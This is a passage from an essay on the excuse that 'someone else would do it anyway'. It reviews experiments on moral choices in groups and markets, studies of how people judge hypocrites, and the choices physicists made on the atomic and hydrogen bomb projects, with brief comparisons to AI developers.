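Repetition had a large effect, but the market had no significant effect. Some of the repetition effect comes from the counting method, since a student who gave in once in ten rounds counts the same as one who gave in every time. Based on each student's typical (median) choice over the ten rounds, the share was about 57% with or without a market, still well above 41%. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people treat a good choice in one round as permission for a worse one in another.

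### Groups in which one person is enough

Falk, Neuber and Szech tested the excuse much more directly in a later experiment, reported in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019). They put 128 people, mostly students, into groups of eight and assigned eight mice to each group. Each person privately chose whether to take €10. If even one member of a group took the money, all eight of the group's mice would die.

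In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, compared with 46.0% of people who decided alone about one mouse. At least one person took it in each of the sixteen groups, so all 128 mice died. The comparison group matches the lone participants in *Morals and Markets* in size and result. They are apparently the same 124 people, so the two mouse experiments are not fully independent.

Falk and colleagues attribute the difference to people's beliefs about whether they are pivotal, meaning whether the outcome depends on their own choice. Suppose a student would give up €50 to save the eight mice. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the other seven will all refuse the money, taking it means an expected loss that she values at €25, so she should turn down the €10. If she thinks the chance is 10%, the expected loss is €5, and she should take the money. Participants behaved roughly like this,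 and those who thought they were less likely to be pivotal took the money more often. But about 18% of those who were certain they made no difference still refused it.

The team repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. Of 121 people who decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of donating €15. Another 120 decided in groups of eight, where the charity would get €120 only if all eight gave up their €10. In these groups, 58.3% of people kept the money, and none of the fifteen groups produced a donation. When the groups played again, knowing that the first donation had failed, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, compared with less than one point among people who decided alone.

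To justify taking the money, participants might have persuaded themselves that they weren't pivotal. Falk and colleagues checked this by paying 87 uninvolved people for accurate estimates of how likely a participant was to be pivotal. The uninvolved people's estimates were about the same as the participants' own, which counts against self-deception.

The excuse was better than participants realised. With 41.7% of people giving up their €10, the chance that seven others would all do so was 0.417 to the seventh power, or about 0.2%, far below participants' average estimate. Almost anyone who refused the money therefore gave up €10 without changing the outcome. The experiment is evidence that the excuse tempts people, but not that the excuse is false.

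It also shows how badly a group can do when every member's excuse is true. The team roughly estimated that the average participant in the mouse groups valued the eight animals' lives at about €71, far more than the €10 on offer. Nearly everyone would have preferred that all eight refuse. The six imaginary chemists, who could have closed their laboratory together, were in the same position.

In another version, 240 people decided about the charity's €120 one after another, and each could see how many earlier members of the group had kept their money. Once someone had destroyed the donation by keeping their €10, 145 of the 153 people who came later kept theirs too. They are hard to blame, since nothing they did could bring the donation back.

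In the first round, 43% of the people who went first kept the money, about the same as people deciding alone. The other seventeen gave it up, and on average they thought there was roughly a one in three chance that all the others would do the same. Only two of the seventeen donations survived. In the second round, 77% of those who went first kept the money. These results are discouraging for a scientist who hopes that his refusal will start one of Glover's spirals, although a donation that any one of eight people can destroy is about the hardest possible test. A laboratory that needs several scarce specialists would be easier to stop.

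### Does a social norm block the excuse?

People might be less willing to use the excuse when everyone agrees that the act is wrong. Bartling and Özdemir studied this in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), a series of experiments on selfish choices that another participant could make instead. In their 2017 working paper of the same title, they reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. When there was no such norm, people acted more selfishly if someone else could step in. Bartling and Özdemir were more cautious in the published version, writing only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

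Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman found in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* that people may use the excuse even when they agree that the act is wrong. Groups of five buyers and five sellers in Amsterdam traded for small profits, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. In one market each person could make only one trade, and in another each could make up to three, so anyone who held back reduced the total possible harm. In a third market any trader could make all fifteen trades, so one person's restraint prevented no harm if the others kept trading.

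In the third market, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing, compared with 16% and 32% in the other two. In the last few of these trades, a buyer and a seller had only €0.20 to share. Participants nevertheless rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, and 841 of 1,022 told Ziegler and colleagues that it is socially inappropriate to take €1 instead of giving UNICEF €1.50. Most participants therefore broke a social norm once they were replaceable.

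To test whether a few unscrupulous traders had done most of the damage in the unrestricted market, Ziegler and colleagues filled some markets only with people who had shown middling concern for the charity. Those markets did just as badly. The researchers also tried to change people's beliefs directly. Before a late trade, they told some groups about an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had been active at that point, and others about a session in which nobody had been. People who heard about the busy session were more active.

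This is the best evidence that expecting others to act changes what people do, because the experimenters decided which participants received which information. The reason for the change is less certain. Participants who learn that almost everybody trades may conclude that refusing is pointless, or that trading is acceptable. In a study of consumers, the economists Danzer and Holzmann found that the excuse changed people's beliefs about how common selfish behaviour is and how far others accept it. A norm that restrains people at first may therefore weaken as they hear the excuse more often.

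### From ten euros to a company

Falk and colleagues compare their participants with Boris Johnson, who as British foreign secretary in 2016 opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He told Parliament that other Western countries would rapidly fill the gap, with "nothing like the same compunctions or criteria or respect for humanitarian law". Johnson was claiming both that Britain would be replaced and that its replacement would be worse. The older chemist makes the second claim too when he offers George the job, and safety-motivated developers make it about their rivals.

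None of these experiments tests that claim. In the mouse groups, the same eight mice die whoever takes the money, so nobody can save any by taking it. Falk and colleagues suspect that such claims are often "mere excuses rather than sound justifications". They may be right, but to decide whether Johnson was right, we would need evidence about what the other arms suppliers would have sold and on what terms.

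A student in the laboratory also knows exactly what harm she may cause, decides within minutes and can't talk to the other seven. Someone founding a company has months to think, can try to reach an agreement with competitors, and may create the competition that later serves as the excuse. The larger stakes could make a founder more or less willing to go ahead, since a fortune is more tempting than €10 and a catastrophe is a much stronger reason to refuse than a dead mouse. The experiments give good grounds for checking a founder's excuse carefully, because people find such excuses attractive even when they disapprove of the act, but the experiments can't show whether that founder's excuse is valid.

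### How observers judge a mismatch

People who have used the excuse don't always think it clears them. Andrew Fastow, finance chief of the energy company Enron, went to prison for helping to hide its losses. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He compared it to excusing a murder because someone else would have committed it.

Observers are especially hard on people who condemn what they themselves do. In two more experiments in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, participants took a person's condemnation of bad behaviour as better evidence of good conduct than a direct statement that the person behaved well. They also thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music and condemned it than of someone who downloaded music and flatly denied doing so. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites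 Because They Deceive Us*, participants saw "honest hypocrites", who admitted the behaviour they condemned, as no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The admission removed only the extra dislike, so a developer's openness may likewise not reduce any blame people attach to building the technology.

Research by Huppert and colleagues, described on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggests that people who admit to a nuanced moral position can fare even worse than hypocrites. The research concerned people who were open about dishonesty, but audiences might also punish developers who say "This technology may kill us, and we are right to build it", since that is a nuanced position too.

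The closest parallel to a developer who warns that their technology is dangerous may be a climate researcher with a large carbon footprint. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber surveyed about 3,000 Americans, who read invented stories about a climate researcher advising people to save energy. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the researcher scored 0.55 if he used little energy at home and 0.00 if he used a lot. Attari said in Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016) that she and her co-authors should cut their footprints too.

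Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, repeated the test with 3,646 people and added a policy proposal to each story. Credibility was 0.51 for the frugal researcher and 0.07 for the wasteful one. Part of that gap comes from the measure, because one of its six questions asked whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice. That question could account for at most 0.33 of the 0.44 difference, if every answer to it was at the top of the scale for the frugal researcher and at the bottom for the wasteful one.

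Support for the researcher's policies fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six proposals. For renewable energy, the most popular proposal, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. So people can think much less of the person proposing a policy and still largely accept the policy. This is reasonable, because a scientist's electricity bill has no bearing on whether a carbon tax would work. AI developers give several reasons for their conduct, but the wasteful researcher gave none, so the surveys don't show how much a reason would have helped him.

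In a further survey of 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues tested whether a researcher could regain credibility. Participants judged him mainly on his current behaviour. A researcher who had flown all over the world to give talks, but now flew only twice a year, was about as credible as one with a small carbon footprint.

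## The atomic bomb: why Rotblat left and others stayed

The physicists who first pressed for an atomic bomb feared that German physicists would build one for Hitler. Unlike George, they had no keener colleague waiting to take their jobs. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany in 1933, worked out that autumn how a nuclear chain reaction might work. If an atom split by one neutron gave off two, each of those could split another atom. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he knew what this would mean because he had read an H. G. Wells novel about a war with atomic bombs. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

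Before Szilard pushed for the work, he tried to hold it back. In early 1939, in New York, he proposed that physicists in Britain, France and America stop publishing evidence that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Enrico Fermi, who was studying the same question at Columbia, put the chance of a chain reaction at 10% and called that remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi agreed to delay publication anyway, until Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its own results. Szilard wanted the others to stay silent even then, since Joliot would be at a disadvantage if he couldn't see their work, but the Columbia physicists published. It took only one group publishing to end the silence, much as it took only one person to doom the mice in Falk, Neuber and Szech's experiment.

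In the summer of 1939 Szilard began to worry that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo. He visited Albert Einstein on Long Island and drafted the letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, that Einstein signed. Roosevelt appointed a committee, and the army's representative on it promised $2,000 for graphite.

Szilard could hardly have argued that another American scientist would have done the same, because by his account nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. His justification depended on what Germany would do. Two refugee physicists in Britain independently reasoned the same way. Frisch and Peierls (1940) wrote in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that no shelter would give effective protection and that the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar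 bomb". They wanted production to start quickly even if Britain never meant to use the weapon, which they thought might be "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country" because it would kill so many civilians (quoted in American Nuclear Society, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*).

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought of the bomb in February 1939 and tried to forget the idea, because he believed that scientists shouldn't make weapons of mass destruction. Germany's invasion of Poland changed his mind, he said in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, and by the end of the year he was in Liverpool doing experiments for a bomb. He never intended anyone to use it, even against Germany. "I convinced myself", he wrote in his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", that only the threat of retaliation could stop the Germans from using theirs (reproduced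 in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*).

### What the deterrence argument needed

Rotblat's justification for working on the bomb held only if Germany was reasonably likely to build one and an Allied bomb could stop Hitler from using his. The physicists also had to trust their own governments to use the bomb only as a threat.

An example with invented numbers shows how the first two conditions work together. Suppose that Germany's use of a bomb would be ten times as bad as the harm the Allied bomb would add by existing. Let *p* be the chance that Germany builds one in time, and *d* the chance that an Allied bomb would deter its use. Building the Allied bomb is worthwhile only if 10 × *p* × *d* is greater than 1. If *d* is 50%, *p* has to be above 20%. A physicist who joined when *p* seemed to be 50% should therefore leave once it seems to be 10%, without waiting for proof that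 it is zero.

Rotblat later decided that *d* had been close to zero. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) reports that he concluded Hitler would have used the bomb whatever the consequences, and that his own argument for working on it had therefore been wrong from the start. Rotblat may have been too hard on himself. Germany made thousands of tons of nerve gas during the war and never used it in battle, which suggests that Hitler could be deterred.

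### How the condition failed

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on the chain reaction, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence to support this and assumed that the Germans were as well informed as he was. Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Germany was deciding at about that time not to give a bomb priority. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was going nowhere. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, told members of Congress that America was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured territory for German nuclear research,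 found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. When the British sent him their assessment, he replied that he couldn't accept it as final while "definite possibilities" remained that it was wrong. He had a point, because spies can miss things. But nobody can prove that a secret programme doesn't exist, and Wellerstein observes that the prospect of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it could justify nearly anything. By his own standard, Groves could hardly have ruled out a German bomb before Germany surrendered.

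Groves's biographer Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), says that Groves also tried to limit the scientists' news about Germany to keep them working. Anyone who relies on a conditional justification should check whether the condition still holds, and act when it doesn't. The Manhattan Project suggests that they should also decide in advance what evidence would show that it no longer holds, and shouldn't leave the checking to the person who most wants the work finished.

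Rotblat did better on this test than his colleagues, but not perfectly. When he reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, in early 1944, the size of the American effort convinced him that Germany couldn't match it. He stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In March, by his account, Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked but still stayed. In November James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, told him that the Germans weren't working on a bomb, and he asked to leave at once, according to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*. He told a correspondent for The New York Review of Books that he left because of this news, not Groves's remark. So he acted promptly once he had something close to proof, but by then he had worked for most of a year on a weapon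 he already suspected wasn't needed for its original purpose.

His motives may also have been less simple than his essay suggests. Brown, who wrote a biography of Rotblat, calls the departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" but "no less noble" in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), and has argued that the British partly pushed him out. According to Wellerstein's summary of the argument, French scientists on the project wanted to go home and see Joliot, by then a known Communist, which alarmed Groves and gave Chadwick a reason to remove everyone from his team who wasn't British. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers are inconsistent with his account. If Brown is right, Rotblat's departure is weaker evidence of what conscience alone can make a person do, though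 it still fits the reason he had given for joining.

Rotblat's refusal was unlikely to start the kind of spiral Glover describes, in which one person's refusal leads others to refuse, because security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland, and he didn't publish the full story for forty years.

### Why the others stayed

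Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his essay reprinted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, lists the reasons they gave for staying. Rotblat adds that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The most common reason for staying was curiosity, which doesn't justify building a weapon. These physicists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and felt they should join the debate about using the bomb only after a test. But waiting left them little time to speak up. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, three weeks before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August. By the time of the test, the government's advisers had already recommended using the bomb.

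Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. This was a much better reason, since the war was killing people every day, but it changed the project's purpose. Deterring Germany required only that the Allies possess a bomb, whereas ending the war with Japan meant threatening or attacking a country that had none. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind. A physicist could honestly adopt the new purpose, but needed to justify it afresh, counting Japanese deaths and the risk of an arms race as well as American lives.

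Szilard complained that chemists in Chicago asked only whether dropping the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. The question reminded him of Germans in the early 1930s, who used to ask, "suppose I would oppose this, what good would I do?" and then did nothing. His comparison is a fair warning about the replaceability argument, but the chemists were asking what the bomb would do, not whether their own opposition would matter. Szilard had himself reasoned from consequences when he asked Roosevelt to start the work.

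Some of those who hoped to save American lives planned to help prevent any further use of the bomb once peace came. Scientists did gain influence after the war. Time described a "gathering revolt" among them against a policy based on secrecy, though they were also concerned about the freedom of their own research. But Rotblat had influence too, even though he had left. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. His work on the bomb probably helped him gain that influence, but he hadn't needed to stay until the end.

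Another group agreed that the project should have stopped when Germany dropped out of the race, but feared that taking a stand alone would damage their careers. They come close to weakness of will. But they could have answered that believing the project should stop didn't commit them to leaving, since one resignation wouldn't have stopped it. Like the six imaginary chemists, they needed an agreement with one another, and wartime secrecy made that very hard to reach.

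### Trying to limit the bomb's use

Szilard stayed and tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. By the spring of 1945, he recalled, "it was not clear what we were working for". He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, who died before Szilard could deliver it. Truman's office sent him to James Byrnes, the future secretary of state, whose arguments had nothing to do with Germany. Byrnes asked how the government could get money for atomic research out of Congress if it had nothing to show for the $2 billion already spent. He also thought the bomb might make the Soviet Union more manageable.

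In June seven scientists from the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). *The Franck Report* recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The scientists expected readers to find it strange that they had started work on a weapon and then did not want to use it. They wrote that they had hurried only because they feared a German bomb. An army censor inked out the next sentence.

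Franck and colleagues predicted that without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after America revealed the bomb, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome its head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck and colleagues also argued that if an agreement was impossible and a race inevitable, the United States should keep the bomb secret for longer to delay the start of the race and build up a larger lead.

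Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The government's scientific panel submitted its advice four days later. Its members were Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) acknowledges an "obligation to our nation to use the weapons" to help save American lives. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using it, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*.

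Szilard then appealed to his colleagues on moral grounds. *Szilard petition, cover letter* (Szilard, 1945), sent out with his first draft, told them that if they kept silent they would have less excuse than the Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. The draft asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in that phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. A milder version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), drew 70 signatures. It asked that America not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard and his co-signers wrote that they had once feared a German atomic attack, but that "with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted". They responded by asking for limits on the bomb's use rather than refusing to work on it.

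The petition never reached Truman. Franck and others would sign only if it went through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to the army. Groves kept it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office while Truman was in Europe. An army officer later explained that "no useful purpose would be served" by forwarding it, because the proper authorities had already settled the question. After the war someone in the administration sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, takes this as a sign of retaliation, so the scientists who feared for their careers may have been right to do so.

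Neither document changed how America used the bomb. The scientists had the most bargaining power while the project's main problems were unsolved, and by July 1945 they had solved most of them. A group that had demanded a say in 1943 might have achieved more, although the army could have replaced its members.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Some physicists also considered whether the first atomic explosion might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller, who later championed the hydrogen bomb, suggested that the heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing more heat and burning the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the idea to Bethe and others. At Los Alamos, where Bethe headed the theoretical division, Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski.

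Konopinski and his colleagues compared the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose, and found that the air would cool faster than the burning could spread. In a 1991 interview quoted by a Physics Forums user, undefined314, Bethe said Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin were a little more cautious when they wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the test. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because their reasoning was complex and had little experimental support.

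The best-known number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton and published her account in 1959. She wrote that he would have halted the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. If so, Compton had decided what level of risk would make him stop. But Bethe denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability, because ignition was impossible. Buck's version is also hard to reconcile with the 1946 argument, which compares gains and losses of energy and doesn't yield such a probability. Compton may have mentioned a limit in conversation even though no one had calculated a probability to compare with it.

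A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives among the 2.3 billion or so people alive in 1945, before counting the loss of all later generations. Nobody asked those people whether they accepted the risk. The three-in-a-million limit is about three times stricter than the target for bridges that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, but a bridge can kill only the people on or near it.

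It would also have been very difficult to show that the chance was below the limit. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake in the calculation and, given such a mistake, a 1 in 100 chance that the air would ignite. Those figures alone put the risk at ten in a million, more than three times the limit, however reassuring the calculation was. Physicists who were sure the calculation was right could consistently go ahead with the test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would wipe out all life on earth. The flash was so much longer and brighter than James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

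## The hydrogen bomb: Bethe's opposition and participation

In 1942, Edward Teller proposed a hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the "Super". It would use the heat of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei such as those of uranium, to fuse light nuclei such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Designers can make a hydrogen bomb more powerful just by adding fuel. Few people worked on the idea until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller and his allies then demanded an all-out effort to build the Super, and the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin one.

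### The advisers' answer

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949. All eight advised against an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, even though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed a majority annex. They argued that a weapon with no upper limit on its power would be useful mainly for killing civilians, and "might become a weapon of genocide". They also feared the radioactivity from even a few large explosions, and expected the bomb to turn world opinion against the United States. They answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build one by saying that an American programme wouldn't deter it, and that America's many atomic bombs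 would be enough for reprisals. They hoped the United States could set an example by not developing the bomb.

The members objected to the hydrogen bomb but not to nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they encouraged the commission to make atomic bombs for battlefield use and to study whether it could produce more fissile material. They also supported tests of "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient. These positions were consistent because the members thought the hydrogen bomb was far more dangerous and added little military value.

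Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex in stronger language, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to declare that starting to develop it was ethically wrong and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought that instruments could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors, and that America would still have its atomic bombs.

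Despite their language, Fermi and Rabi left more room for building the bomb than the majority, who wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and Rabi wanted that decision to depend on the Soviet response to the proposal. According to The New York Review of Books, Rabi wanted to build the bomb only if an attempt to reach something like a test ban failed. His position resembles the conditional promise open to the six imaginary chemists, with the advantage that each side could check whether the other had kept its word. Nobody tried this approach, and an essay in The New York Review of Books notes that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

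### Teller's case

Teller had written to Fermi in October 1945 that if the hydrogen bomb was possible, they could delay it by some years but not prevent it. By 1949 he and the other advocates were saying that Soviet success was just a matter of time. Herbert York summarizes the rest of their case in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. They argued that if the United States held back, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power, and at worst be surrendering. They saw no moral difference between developing this weapon and any other. York knew the advocates well because he had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which Teller had campaigned for.

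The commissioners told President Truman in a memorandum, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they couldn't settle the question themselves. Most of them agreed with the advisers, but Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950 and ordered the work to go ahead.

### Bethe changes sides

In October 1949, Teller asked Hans Bethe to return to Los Alamos full-time, and Bethe declined. Four days after Truman's announcement, Bethe and eleven other physicists called on the United States to pledge never to use a hydrogen bomb first. Bethe (1950) set out his objections that April in *The Hydrogen Bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He argued that Americans and Soviets quarrelled mainly about means, so Americans would invalidate their own cause if they used "means that can only be termed mass slaughter". He agreed that it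 was better to lose one's life than one's liberty, but thought that a war with hydrogen bombs would destroy both.

Bethe also doubted that the hydrogen bomb was much use. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root of its energy, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima would flatten buildings out to about ten miles instead of one, destroying only a hundred times the area. The Soviet Union had few cities large enough to justify such a bomb, whereas the United States had many, and a submarine could reach those near the coast. Bethe thought ordinary atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

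Bethe did accept one valid reason for building the hydrogen bomb, to stop the Soviet Union from using its own. This makes his later work less of a reversal than it looks. But he wanted the government to say openly that it was building the bomb only for that purpose, and to promise not to use it first. The government never made that promise, so when he joined the programme he was helping to make a weapon that it might use first, which he had called indefensible.

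Bethe went to Los Alamos around 1 April 1950 to defend the advisers' position and met "almost universal hostility". That summer he began working on the bomb. He gave his reasons in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (Bethe, 1982), an essay he wrote in 1954 and published after the government declassified it. He had hoped to prove that nobody could make the bomb, which would have left both countries safer than any treaty could.

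The essay doesn't mention the Korean War, which began in June 1950. Years later, Bethe told an interviewer that the war had changed his mind, because the conflict with communism suddenly looked as if it might become a world war. He also said that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that he might be able to promote disarmament from inside Los Alamos. He said it had all seemed logical, but he sometimes wished his idealism had been more consistent.

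The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Someone who joined because Korea had made the bomb necessary would want it to work, but Bethe says he wanted it to fail. In either case he could have wanted to find out whether it would work, since a failure would reassure both sides and a success would at least mean that the Soviets were not alone in having the bomb. He probably did hope it would fail. In 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly over his attitude to the hydrogen bomb, and Bethe had little to gain by telling officials that year that he had joined with that hope.

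For some months the evidence favoured him. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett checked calculations that Teller's group had made in 1946 and found them wrong. Teller's design would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Ulam and Fermi did further calculations that summer and found more problems. So within a year of calling the bomb evil, Fermi was working on it too. He hadn't promised to stay away if the government went ahead. At Oppenheimer's security hearing, he said his view in 1949 had been that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (quoted in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Truman had rejected that course by the time Fermi made his calculations.

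But Bethe's plan had a flaw. Calculations could show that a particular design wouldn't work, but not that every possible design would fail, and the people looking for obstacles were well placed to find a way round them. The advisers had warned in 1949 that it might take many tests to establish that no workable model existed. In March 1951 Teller and Ulam wrote up half of a new design, and within a month Teller had the other half. The complete design used radiation from a small atomic bomb to compress and ignite a separate mass of fusion fuel, which could be as large as the designers liked. It surprised Bethe as much as the discovery of fission had surprised physicists.

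Bethe's original reason for joining no longer applied, but unlike Rotblat, he stayed. He was at Los Alamos in early 1952 when the theorists ran into serious difficulties with Mike, the first full test device, and solved them. Mike exploded on 1 November 1952 with the force of 10 million tons of TNT, roughly a thousand times that of the first atomic bombs.

The new design changed the advisers' minds as well. Bethe quotes testimony that they would never have opposed the bomb in 1949 if this had been the proposal. That is hard to reconcile with the majority's statement that nobody should ever produce one, since a better design doesn't kill fewer civilians. If the testimony is right, either doubts about whether the bomb would work influenced the advisers more in 1949 than the annexes suggest, or they had since come to think that anyone who held back would lose the race.

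### Was Bethe consistent?

In 1954 Bethe still called the development of the bomb "a calamity" and thought the government should have explored an agreement first. He defended his own part in it by arguing that anyone already in a race "clearly must endeavor to win it".

A person can consistently try to prevent a race and then try to win it, just as they can vote against a war and then fight in it. But Bethe's defence also requires that losing would have been very bad, and he half denies this in the same essay. He wrote that even if the Soviets had built the bomb and the Americans hadn't, the position "would not be untenable". He did think the balance of power was better with an American bomb than without one. That is enough to make his conduct coherent, but a better balance of power is a modest benefit to weigh against a calamity.

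Bethe's remark that someone else would have done the work is less convincing. The National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department* quotes a physicist on the project who could name only three senior scientists who joined full-time from universities: Teller, John Wheeler and Lothar Nordheim. He called Bethe, Fermi and John von Neumann "a trio of brilliant consultants". Los Alamos did find younger people, and its Theoretical Division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950. But while the older chemist had a keen substitute ready for George's job, Los Alamos had no equivalent substitute for Bethe. The laboratory would have taken every willing physicist of his standing, so he didn't displace anyone by joining.

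The programme would very likely have succeeded without Bethe, since Teller and Ulam supplied the decisive idea. He may have brought the test forward by weeks or months, though nobody can say how many. He credited the whole group with solving the problems of 1952.

### Would the Soviet Union have built it anyway?

Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began before Truman's announcement. In June 1948 the physicist Igor Tamm was ordered to help a team studying whether such a bomb was feasible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. He brought in several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, who later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize. Truman's announcement may still have sped up the work. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after it, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build a hydrogen bomb and set deadlines for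 them. Bethe did not know about the order, but he suspected something similar in his April article, writing that the American decision "may well have caused them to make the same decision".

Sakharov thought that American restraint would have made no difference. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood what the weapon could do. He believed that if the Americans had given it up, the Soviet leaders would have taken this as a trick or a sign of stupidity, and pressed on either way. He also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's proposal for an agreement, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990).

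This testimony is valuable because Sakharov spent years opposing the Soviet state and had no wish to flatter or excuse it. But he was a junior physicist in 1950 and didn't take part in Stalin's decisions. He also had a personal reason to believe that the race was unavoidable, since he had taken part in it. In a passage reproduced in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he wrote that the most important of his motives was "the inner certainty that this work was indispensable". Eisenhower and Sagdeev, two friends who reviewed his memoirs in *Sakharov in His Own Words*, found that he felt closer to Teller than to Oppenheimer.

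The Soviet physicists gave much the same reason as the Americans. Each group could point to the other's programme as proof that it had to continue, and each was partly right, because the other was reasoning the same way. An agreement is the usual way out of such a situation, but Sakharov rejected that too. Bethe disagreed. He thought the Soviets might well have refused to sign, but that if they had signed they wouldn't have cheated, because nobody could trust a hydrogen bomb without testing it and other countries would notice the test. Stalin's record makes Sakharov's view more likely, but the evidence can't settle the question because neither government asked the other for an agreement.

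### What would waiting have cost?

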